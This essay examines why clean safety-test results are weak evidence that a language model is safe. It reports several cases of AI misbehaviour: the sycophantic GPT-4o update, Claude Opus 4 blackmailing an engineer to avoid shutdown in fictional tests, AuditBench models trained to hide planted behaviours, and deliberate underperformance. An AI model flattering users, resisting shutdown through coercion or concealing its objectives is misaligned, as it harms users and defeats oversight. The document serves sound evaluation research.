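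Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a sample may be too small to capture the extreme tail. Their results are consistent with this, since the average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 sampled queries to about 20 with 1,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 real user prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tried, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the forecast was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model, and larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. These are harsh conditions, because each forecast used only 44 prompts and the figures cover only the worst size for each model.

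With larger samples, the forecasts were often too high instead. Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 WildChat conversations to forecast the highest value among 50,000 for each of five scores, including reply length and toxicity. The average forecast was too high for four of the five. They suggest that some of these scores have a ceiling, so the real values level off while the forecasts keep rising.

Each forecast of the probability of an offensive first word covered ten times as many prompts as the sample it was based on. The average forecast was too low with samples of 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer could not have corrected these errors with a standard safety margin, because even their direction depended on the sample size.

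Schwarzer and Niekum also found that fitting the line to ten points tends to place it too high, even when the tail is perfectly straight. That may help explain why only 34% of the original forecasts were too low, when an unbiased method would be too low half the time. This bias towards caution is useful, but it comes from how the points are plotted and offers little protection against kinds of query missing from the sample.

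Angell and colleagues tested forecasts based on the probability of any harmful reply, not of one chosen sentence. They used their estimates for 30% of the Grok-3 rewordings to accurately predict the worst case among the remaining 70%. But the unseen set was only about 2.3 times as large as the sample, and because the split was random, nearly every request had rewordings in both sets. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the worst case among new wordings of familiar requests, which is much easier than doing so for unfamiliar requests.

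A developer can check part of the assumption before release by fitting the line to a random 1,000 of its queries and predicting the worst of 100,000 others that it has also run. Jones and colleagues did essentially this, and their longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. They expect the method to extend smoothly to billions of queries, because the line would be only a little longer on a logarithmic plot. This step is larger than it looks on the plot, because every extra factor of ten brings in kinds of query that were too rare to appear in any of the checks.

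All these forecasts also assume that sampled and future queries come from the same distribution, but attackers change their queries when the old ones fail. Schwarzer and Niekum used a game where users try to make a model reveal a password. They drew the sample from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment queries from the others. The typical error rose from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000, and 67 of 70 forecasts were too low.

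They propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small sample and a large simulated deployment, and trained the model to make the forecast from the sample match the worst case in the deployment. In the password game, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. Their first attempt with the toxic prompts also made the forecasts much more accurate, but the models then answered most ordinary questions with strings of asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

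## Failures that no test looks for

Every estimate so far has started from a failure that somebody defined in advance. Jones and colleagues could forecast how readily a model would explain dangerous chemicals because they had decided to look for that. But if nobody wrote a test for a failure, or the grader doesn't recognise it, a perfect pass rate puts no upper limit on how often it happens. Computer scientists met the same problem in the 1970s, when some hoped to find tests that would miss no errors.

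### When a pass would prove a program correct

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved a theorem that seems to contradict Dijkstra: properly structured tests can show that a program contains no errors. The theorem concerns rules for choosing tests, which testers call criteria. For a program that classifies triangles, a criterion might be "include at least one triangle of each type". A pass proves the program correct if the criterion meets two conditions:

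- Reliability: all test sets that satisfy the criterion give the same verdict, so either all of them pass or all of them expose an error.
- Validity: if the program contains an error, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion exposes it.

"Reliability" here does not refer to failure rates. The University of Washington's *Consistent and complete* defines the same two conditions but uses the clearer names in its title.

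If a criterion meets both conditions and a program passes one of the criterion's test sets, the program has no error. If it had one, some test set of the criterion would expose it (validity), so every test set would (reliability), including the one the program passed.

A test criterion can easily be reliable without being valid, or valid without being reliable. One that always picks the same single input is reliable because it can give only one verdict. *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), a survey of the field, includes Weyuker and Ostrand's result that every criterion is reliable, valid or both for any given program. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error that none of the criterion's test sets expose, so they all pass and the criterion is reliable. A developer whose model passes ten versions of a suite has learned that the versions agree, which they would also do if all ten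 missed the same failure.

Goodenough and Gerhart's theorem is useful only to testers who can show that their tests meet its conditions. In *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, Howden (1976) proved that no algorithm can produce, for every program, a finite set of tests sure to expose any error, so no general method can guarantee that the conditions are met.

Every program has a sufficient set of tests, meaning a set it passes only if it is correct. For a faulty program, one input on which it fails is enough, and for a correct program any input will do. It is hard to find such a set without already knowing whether the program is correct. For example, a program might take a number x, run another program for x steps, and print 1 if the other program has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. If its specification is to print 0 every time, it is correct only if the other program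 never stops. A procedure that always found a sufficient set of tests would make it possible to determine, for every program, whether it ever stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

The theorem does not strictly apply to language models, because they accept only a limited length of text and so have a finite number of possible inputs. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens, which is too many to test.

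### Why a few loads are enough for a bridge

An engineer who has measured how far a bridge bends under 10, 20 and 40 tonnes can be fairly sure how far it will bend under 30. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), engineers can draw broad conclusions from a few sample points because physical phenomena are continuous. Limited testing of software can rarely support such conclusions.

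Engineers took guidance software that had worked well on the Ariane 4 rocket and reused it on Ariane 5, which flew a faster path. A number related to the rocket's speed became too large for the 16 bits that held it, and the first Ariane 5 was lost less than a minute into its flight. The largest value a signed 16-bit number can hold is 32,767, so tests at 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 would all have passed without revealing the problem.

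A language model usually gives similar replies to similar prompts, but wording can't be varied by arbitrarily small amounts, and a small change sometimes alters the reply a great deal, as Angell and colleagues found when they rephrased requests. Testing several similar prompts therefore doesn't add much evidence, yet a pass on one doesn't show that the model would pass on the others.

### Dividing the inputs into classes

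A natural way to choose tests is to divide all possible inputs into classes whose members the program should treat alike, and then test a few from each. Engineers call this partition testing. Safety testers do it when they divide requests by policy area, language or the user's age. One test per class would be enough if the program handled either all of the inputs in each class correctly or none of them.

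In the late 1970s, textbooks disagreed about whether dividing a program's inputs into classes and testing each class was better than picking inputs at random. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, recount that one textbook called random testing "probably the poorest" method, while another recommended it for a program's final tests. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos tried to settle the question by simulation. They divided the inputs of imaginary programs into 25 or 50 classes. Each class had a 2% chance of being one where the program failed on nearly every input. In the other classes, the program failed on less than 5% of inputs. They compared one test from each class with the same number of tests drawn at random.

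Partition testing and random testing did almost equally well. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this hard to believe and repeated the simulation. With 25 classes, partition testing found at least one failure 75% of the time and random testing 66%. Duran and Ntafos reckoned that 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests. Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of classes, the failure rates and the number of tests per class, and random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

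A simple case shows why the gap between partition testing and random testing is so small. Suppose a model's inputs fall into 1,000 equally common classes, and the model fails on every input in one class and on no others. Partition testing, with one test per class, is certain to find the failure. A thousand random tests will find it with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. This case is about as favourable to partition testing as any with equally common classes and one test per class.

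Partition testing can also do far worse than random testing, as Weyuker and Jeng proved in 1991. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 classes are narrow kinds of harmful request that the model always handles well. The last class is ordinary conversation, which makes up 99% of use, and the model fails in 1% of it. One test per class has a 1% chance of finding a failure, while 1,000 random conversations would almost certainly contain several. Chen and colleagues describe a safe rule, which is to give each class tests in proportion to its size. Under certain conditions, partition testing then does at least as well as random testing wherever the failures are.

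Hamlet and Taylor concluded that dividing inputs into classes helps when testers have reason to expect failures in particular classes, but that covering everything systematically gains little by itself. They suggested extra tests for code that had failed before, code by the project's least experienced programmer, and code that made its designer uneasy. They also thought that targeted tests were the only way to find catastrophic failures, which are too rare for random tests to catch.

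Even when testers choose input classes carefully, passing every test reveals little about the failure rate. Hamlet and Taylor calculated that one passed test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that a program fails less than about 1 time in 25. Testers also can't design classes to catch faults they haven't imagined. Some set of classes would expose every fault in a program, but testers would have to know the faults to choose it. Hamlet and Taylor compare this to an archer who shoots first and then paints the target where the arrow landed.

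### What coverage could mean for a neural network

A test can't find a bug in a line of code it never runs, so programmers also look for gaps in a suite by measuring coverage, the share of the program's code that runs during the tests.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined how well coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, predicts how many errors the tests catch. They built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs, the longest with 724,000 lines of code, by picking at random from the tests each program's developers had written. For every suite, they measured the coverage and the share of small, deliberately planted errors it caught.

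Test suites with higher coverage generally caught more errors, but largely because they contained more tests. For Joda Time, a library that handles dates, the rank correlation between coverage and effectiveness was at least 0.80 across all suites but practically zero among suites of the same size. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, the correlation fell from 0.94 across all suites to between 0.46 and 0.85 among suites of the same size, which is still useful. Stricter kinds of coverage, similar to the kind US aviation rules require for the most critical software, predicted effectiveness no better. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that low coverage may reveal an inadequate suite, but high coverage does not show that a suite is good. However, few of their suites had very high coverage, the only range in which some earlier studies had found a strong relationship.

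Code coverage is nearly meaningless for a language model. The program that runs the model is short and has few branches, so the prompt "hello" is enough to run almost all of it. The model's behavior depends on billions of learned numbers. Researchers have proposed measuring the share of the network's internal units that at least one test strongly activates. This measure has the same weakness as code coverage, because a test can activate a unit without triggering the failures that involve it. A failure may also depend on a combination of units that no test has activated together.

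Measuring how many of the developer's own rules the suite covers may be more useful. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave. Someone could go through it and mark each rule that no release test covers. Passing one test per rule would still be weak evidence that the model follows the rules, but the developer can at least find the untested rules before release.

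### A grader that misses failures

A test is of little use unless somebody can tell whether the output was right. Software engineers call whatever makes this judgement the test oracle. Hamlet and Taylor warned that large-scale random testing is impractical without an automatic oracle, and that most programs don't have one. An exception is a pair of programs where one encodes a message and the other decodes it, since the result should match the original. There is no such simple check for whether a reply about medication was dangerous.

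All the bounds on failure rates so far have assumed a grader that never misses. Suppose instead that it catches a fraction s of failures. If the model fails with probability p, a random test now records a failure with probability ps, and the chance of a clean run of n tests is (1 − ps)^n. Setting this to 5% as before gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

For 1,000 clean tests and 10 million conversations a day, the bound changes as follows:

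| Share of failures that the grader catches | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 80% | 0.37% | 37,000 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| 10% | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 million |
| 0% | none | no limit |

Running twice as many tests makes up for a grader that misses half of all failures, but extra tests don't help if the grader misses every failure. Since s differs from one kind of failure to another, a single average for the grader's accuracy would hide the kinds it always misses. If a grader catches 95% of dangerous instructions but never detects flattery, 1,000 clean tests put the rate of dangerous instructions below about 0.32%, yet the model could be flattering the user in every reply.

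A developer can estimate s by giving the grader replies that people have already judged to be failures. If the grader flags 20 out of 20, the 95% lower bound on s is 86%, which raises the bound on the failure rate only from 0.3% to about 0.35%. This new bound holds with at least 90% confidence, because either of the two bounds it combines could be wrong. The developer needs separate examples for each kind of failure, so this check covers only the kinds somebody has thought of.

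A grader that approves everything, because it has broken down or misapplied its instructions, gives every model a perfect score. After a perfect pass, the developer should therefore check the grader by mixing a few known failures into the batch, which takes almost no effort. If the grader doesn't flag them, the developer should discard the result.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On Thursday, 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

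OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before releasing a model update. Prepared evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the update seemed to like it.

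None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, staff had discussed it as a risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But that research was not yet part of the release process. Checking the Model Spec rule by rule for missing tests would have exposed the gap, but running the existing tests ten times as often would not have.

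The trial with users was worse than no test of sycophancy, because it could count flattery as a success. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI acknowledges can favour more agreeable replies. A larger trial would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. OpenAI had also added such ratings to its training signals, and it thinks this probably amplified the problem. The company had tested several changes to the model separately, and each had looked beneficial. It suspects that they made the model sycophantic only in combination.

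The people who came closest to noticing the problem were experienced staff who talk to the model before each release without a list of tests, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to go with the good numbers over their unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

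The case shows the advantage of a tester who can object to something that isn't on a list, but one case can't show that developers should trust uneasy testers over clean results. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out to be fine, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for a misgiving. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, which should catch this failure if it returns. It also promised to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the metrics look good, which has a better chance of catching a failure that nobody has listed yet.

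### Planting flaws to see what a suite catches

The likelihood ratio of a pass depends on how often unsafe models also pass. A developer can estimate that rate by making some unsafe models and running the suite on them.

Engineers use mutation testing to measure how well a test suite catches faults in ordinary software. A tool makes thousands of copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a reversed condition or a deleted function call. It then runs the test suite on every mutant and counts how many the suite catches. In Inozemtseva and Holmes's study, the tool made 27,565 mutants of Apache POI, and the developers' full suite caught 17,935, or 65%.

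Some of the remaining 35% may not have been faulty. Inozemtseva and Holmes give the example of a loop that counts upwards and stops when the counter equals 10. If the tool changes "equals 10" to "is at least 10", the program behaves exactly as before, so no test can catch the change. Sorting these equivalent mutants from real misses by hand takes a long time, so Inozemtseva and Holmes treated every mutant that the full suite missed as equivalent. This worked for comparing parts of a suite with the whole, but a developer who did the same with a safety suite would give it a perfect score by definition.

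A developer can plant flaws in a language model by training. Suppose it trains a different flaw into each of 20 copies of a model. If 14 fail the safety suite and six pass, flawed models pass about 30% of the time. Even if safe models always pass, the likelihood ratio for a pass is at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so an assessor who was 50% confident that a model was safe should be no more than 77% confident after it passes. With only 20 copies, the 95% confidence interval for flawed models' pass rate runs from 12% to 54%, so the maximum ratio could be anywhere from 1.8 to 8.4. If all 20 had failed, flawed models might still pass up to 14% of the time, and the developer could be confident only of a ratio of about 7.

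*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) presents a collection of 56 flawed models for experiments of this kind. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

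They didn't run a fixed suite. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. Besides ordinary chat, the agent could use one extra tool at a time:

| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
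| Chat and a tool that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model continue pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

If we treat every unsuccessful audit as a clean result, the best tool gives a likelihood ratio of at most 2.4, and ordinary chat gives 1.6. For models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, audits succeeded only 22.2% of the time on average, which gives a ratio of at most 1.3. These figures are rough. They may understate what a developer could detect, because naming a flaw is harder than noticing that something is wrong, and a developer could use a stronger agent for much longer than these short audits allowed. But ten guesses per audit is generous, which pushes the figures up. Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of four teams found a model's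 hidden objective in one earlier exercise, but that in another, chat access alone was not enough to identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

A prepared list of scenarios can help an investigation find some problems and distract it from others, as Petri's results illustrate. Petri worked from 106 starting instructions, many of them about opportunities for serious sabotage. Agents that could read its reports identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that only chatted with the models. But they found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60. Agents with the reports questioned the models about a third as often, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents without the reports almost never raised.

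Some planted behaviours appear only in conditions that a fixed suite is unlikely to include. One group of models gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent limited to chat rarely discovered this. A tool made two of these models write the user's side of the conversation, and they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other.

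A model that never properly learned its planted flaw is the counterpart of an equivalent mutant. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models met its preregistered criteria for having learned theirs. Each model had to show its supposed behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B model.

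If four of the six models that passed the invented suite had never learned their flaws, the suite caught 14 of 16 flawed models rather than 14 of 20, and the highest possible likelihood ratio rises from 3.3 to 8. The developer has to use separate prompts to establish that those four models lack the flaws. If it discards models because the suite failed to catch them, it is assuming that any model that passes has no flaw, and that circular assumption would give any suite a perfect score.

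A more serious objection is that planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so auditors may find these flaws more easily than ones that emerge gradually during ordinary training. If so, the likelihood ratios above are too high. By contrast, Inozemtseva and Holmes cite earlier work on conventional software in which hand-planted faults were harder to detect than real ones, while other studies found mutants to be a fairly good substitute for real faults. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) propose a way to measure how well a set of planted faults represents a particular real one, but it requires a real fault for comparison.

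Developers can check a test suite by running it on models already known to be flawed. For example, OpenAI could run any new test for sycophancy on the version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025. If that version passed, the test would have missed a known case of sycophancy. Models like this are the best check on a suite because nobody designed their flaws, but they are scarce and represent only the failures that somebody noticed.

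## What happens when developers fix a model until it passes

When a safety test exposes a failure, the developer usually changes the model and runs the suite again. This may happen many times before release. The perfect pass in the system card comes from the last run, after the developer has changed the model in response to the same tests. If the model has improved more on those tests than on other inputs, it is overfitted to the suite. Held-out tests, which the developer has not used to train, fix or choose the model, can reveal this.

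A suite can stop being independent of the model in four ways:

- The developer trains on the suite's prompts or on close relatives of them, perhaps without knowing it.
- The developer looks at the prompts that failed and patches the model until they pass.
- The developer builds several candidates and releases one that did well on the suite.
- The developer's staff work on the risks that the suite measures and neglect the rest.

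Developers can do all of this in good faith, and most of it makes the model safer. But it also makes a perfect pass more likely whether or not the model is safe in use, so the likelihood ratio falls.

### Twenty candidates and one lucky pass

Selection is the easiest of these to calculate. A candidate that fails in 0.3% of conversations passes 1,000 random tests with probability 0.997^1000, or about 5%. Suppose the developer has 20 such candidates and their results are independent. The chance that at least one passes is

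$$1-(1-0.05)^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The developer releases the candidate that passed and reports no failures in 1,000 tests. A reader who applies the rule of three will put its failure rate below 0.3%, but the candidate passed by luck and is no better than the other 19. On another 1,000 prompts it would fail three times on average, with a 95% chance of failing at least once. The rule of three holds only if the developer chooses a candidate first and then runs fresh tests on it once.

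A reader who knows how many candidates there were can correct for the selection. The chance that any of k bad candidates passes is at most k times the chance for one, which gives a 95% upper bound of about

$$p \approx \frac{3+\ln k}{n}$$

With 1,000 tests, this is 0.6% for 20 candidates and only 1% for 1,000 candidates. Selection alone therefore weakens the evidence only modestly, as long as the developer discloses the number of candidates.

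Choosing a candidate that passed can even help a developer find a safer model. If ten of the 20 candidates fail only 0.03% of the time, about 7.4 of those ten will pass on average, compared with 0.5 of the worse ten. A candidate picked at random from those that passed then has roughly a 94% chance of being one of the better ones. Candidates from the same developer also tend to fail on the same prompts. If each of the 20 had a 5% chance of passing and they all failed on exactly the same inputs, the chance that any of them passed would still be 5%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers make such similar mistakes that researchers can reuse a test set for longer.

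*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4, and the site let some companies publish only their best score. To measure the effect of chance, the researchers entered the same model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was noise, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model, both finalists on internal tests, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

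Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena, and the votes measure preference rather than safety. But Singh and colleagues describe choosing among several final candidates as very common in model development, and the same arithmetic applies when developers choose by scores on a safety suite.

### A pass after patching

*Software Testing Techniques* (Beizer, 1990) describes a "pesticide paradox" in which every method of finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that the method can't catch. Suppose a model has ten flaws and the test suite exposes seven. The developer fixes those seven, and the model passes. It is now much safer, but it would also have passed if the suite had missed 30 flaws instead of three. The pass confirms that the seven fixes worked but gives no information about the flaws that remain.

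A developer could fix a model by training it to handle only the exact prompts that failed. If those were three out of 1,000 random prompts, the model would pass every test and still fail in about 0.3% of conversations. Almost any model would pass after this training, so a pass would be about as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

Real fixes fall between these extremes. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured where fixes fall when programs repair other programs automatically. The study used 998 buggy versions of six small assignments from a beginners' programming course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor and one generated by a tool. Two repair programs searched for changes that would make the buggy code pass all of the instructor's tests. The median repaired program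 passed only 75% of the tool-generated suite. When the code had already passed most tests before the repair, the repair programs were at least as likely to break something else as to improve the code. This is worrying for developers fixing a model that fails only a few safety tests.

The students overfitted too, and the repair programs did no worse than the students. The students never saw the instructor's tests, and after each submission they learned only how many tests had passed.

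*Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Shinnar and colleagues, 2025) examined the same question for language models, using 449 real bugs from Python projects. One system wrote a fix for each bug and another wrote a visible test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 fixes passed the visible test at the first attempt, but 22% of these failed the project's hidden tests. For the other 220 bugs, the model could revise its work up to 15 times. Another 22 fixes then passed the visible test, but about two thirds of these failed the hidden tests.

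A pass after revision was therefore much weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt, although the bugs left for revision may also have been harder. Even when the model wasn't shown the visible test and was told little more than that its fix still failed, 8 of the 14 fixes that eventually passed that test failed the hidden ones. Overall, the revisions produced a net gain of four correctly fixed bugs.

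In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also makes models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then tried to repair the model by training it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. On the eight standard test questions, malicious answers fell almost to zero. The repair worked less well when a system prompt about coding came before the same questions. The model still occasionally gave malicious answers, mainly to two of the eight.

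### How much each run gives away

A developer who changes a model after seeing its test results puts some information about the tests into the model. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how badly this can mislead an analyst, using data with no pattern. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin flip, so no method can predict the labels correctly more than 50% of the time. They used half the records for training and held out the rest. Their simulated analyst looked for columns that seemed related to the label in the training half, kept only those with the same relation in the held-out half, and combined the 500 strongest. The resulting predictor was right more than 63% of the time on the held-out half and about 50% of the time on new data.

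Checking one column against the held-out half is harmless. But using the results of many such checks to build the predictor, then testing it on the same records, produces a large false effect because 500 small coincidences add up.

Dwork and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting what the developer learns from the test results. In one argument, they count the models that earlier results could have led the developer to. If there are N, the chance that any bad model among them passes is at most N times the chance for a single bad model, so the formula for selection applies with N in place of k.

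Suppose the developer tests up to 20 versions on the same 1,000 secret prompts and stops at the first pass. If it learns only that each earlier version failed, only one sequence of 20 versions is possible, so N is 20. If it also learns how many prompts each version failed, each of the 19 failed runs can have up to 1,000 different results, and N can be as large as 1,000^19.

| What the developer learns from a failed run | 95% upper bound after a pass |
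|---|---|
| Only that it failed | 0.6% |
| How many tests failed | 13% |
| The prompts that failed | none |

The 13% is a worst case, and a developer would have to be very clever to extract that much from the counts. But safety teams usually work under the conditions in the last row, because it is hard to fix a failure without reading it.

Dwork and colleagues also designed a method, called Thresholdout, that limits what an analyst learns from held-out data. If a result from the training data roughly agrees with the held-out data, Thresholdout only confirms it. If the two disagree, it gives the held-out result with random noise added and counts the disagreement toward a fixed limit. An analyst who rarely overfits can therefore ask a very large number of questions before reaching the limit.

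*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine learning competitions, where teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The paper first shows how a team can cheat by submitting k sets of random guesses, keeping those that score better than 50%, and taking a majority vote among them for each item. This inflates the score by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of test items. In the paper's simulation, the final entry scored well on the 4,000 items behind the leaderboard but no better than chance on 8,000 others.

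Under their Ladder method, a team sees a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. A score can't improve by a clear margin very many times, so even a long series of submissions reveals little. The worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions:

$$\text{error} \lesssim \left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

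For 20 versions and 1,000 prompts, this comes to about 0.2, ignoring a constant factor. The method can keep a ranking reliable when the models' accuracies differ widely, but its guarantee is far too coarse to distinguish a failure rate of 0.3% from zero. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can overfit severely when the test sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the sample it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

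Blum and Hardt also point out that developers who keep a change only when it is clearly better than the previous best are in effect following the Ladder, which may explain why reusing a test set often does little harm.

### Ten years on the same images

The best evidence for that view comes from image recognition. By 2019, researchers had spent nearly a decade tuning classifiers on the same two test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new versions of both test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model's accuracy was lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

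The details suggest that this is not overfitting. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues conclude that their new images were slightly harder, and they could almost restore the original scores by using only the easiest ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) likewise finds that scores on public leaderboards and hidden private ones generally move in parallel.

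So people can reuse a test set for years and still learn which model is better. But readers take a perfect pass as a measure of how often a model fails. Although the top CIFAR-10 model stayed first on the new images, its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. A safety suite with slightly easier prompts than real use could mislead in the same way, even without overfitting.

The ImageNet result is also a poor guide to what happens when developers patch a model. ImageNet researchers mostly tried new designs and training methods and tracked one overall score. Safety developers often start from particular failures and train the model to stop producing them, which is much closer to training on the test images.

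### Old safety prompts and new ones

Public safety prompts can get into training data by accident. *PsychoSafe* (2026) built a training set from public sources to teach models to refuse more considerately. It then found that the set contained 37 of the 440 basic prompts in SORRY-Bench, a public safety suite, and removed them before testing. The trained model handled requests like those in its training data well, but it refused only 17% of unsafe prompts from another suite, compared with 59% for the original model.

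Contamination is common in tests of knowledge and skill. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), checks on GPT-3 flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. The effect of contamination on safety tests is harder to predict, because a leaked exam question usually comes with the right answer, while a leaked jailbreak may come with a refusal, a harmful reply or no reply at all.

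Several groups have tested models on both familiar safety prompts and new or rewritten ones, and some of the differences in results are large. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested models that screen prompts for other models. Qwen3Guard-8B did best on public prompts, judging 91.0% of them correctly, but it judged only 33.8% of 145 newly written prompts correctly. *Intent Laundering* (2026) describes rewriting the prompts of AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, to remove alarming words while keeping the harmful purpose. On the rewritten prompts, ten models, including some with a reputation for safety, no longer looked safe.

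Overfitting may not be the main cause of either gap. The public prompts for the screening models were openly harmful, while the new ones hid the harm in their context. Harm is harder to recognise without alarming words, even for a model that has never encountered AdvBench. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) used AI agents to update a suite from 2024, and the new prompts were harder on average. Scores fell most among models that already complied with many harmful requests. If overfitting were the main cause, the models with the best old scores would probably have dropped most, so harder prompts seem the better explanation.

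New prompts aren't always harder, either. In *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment* (2026), models that judge whether an AI agent's conduct is safe did consistently worse when a rewritten case hid the danger behind technical language. But other rewrites made some models too cautious instead of too lenient.

### Perfect scores on the blackmail test

A case Anthropic has published is clearer because the company could compare different kinds of training on the same model. In 2025 its researchers put models in fictional situations where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test.

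Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in a longer report also called *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how the company achieved this result. They first wrote thousands of situations that resembled the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on replies that avoided the misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also discussed the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of this data lowered it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate, held-out assessment. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without making the model much safer.

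Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, produced the same improvement on the test. These conversations looked quite unlike the test, and the model trained on them also did better on the broader assessment.

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on imitations of the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Haiku 4.5 and those later models all have perfect scores on the test, so the score doesn't show whether a model practised on imitations or learned something more general.

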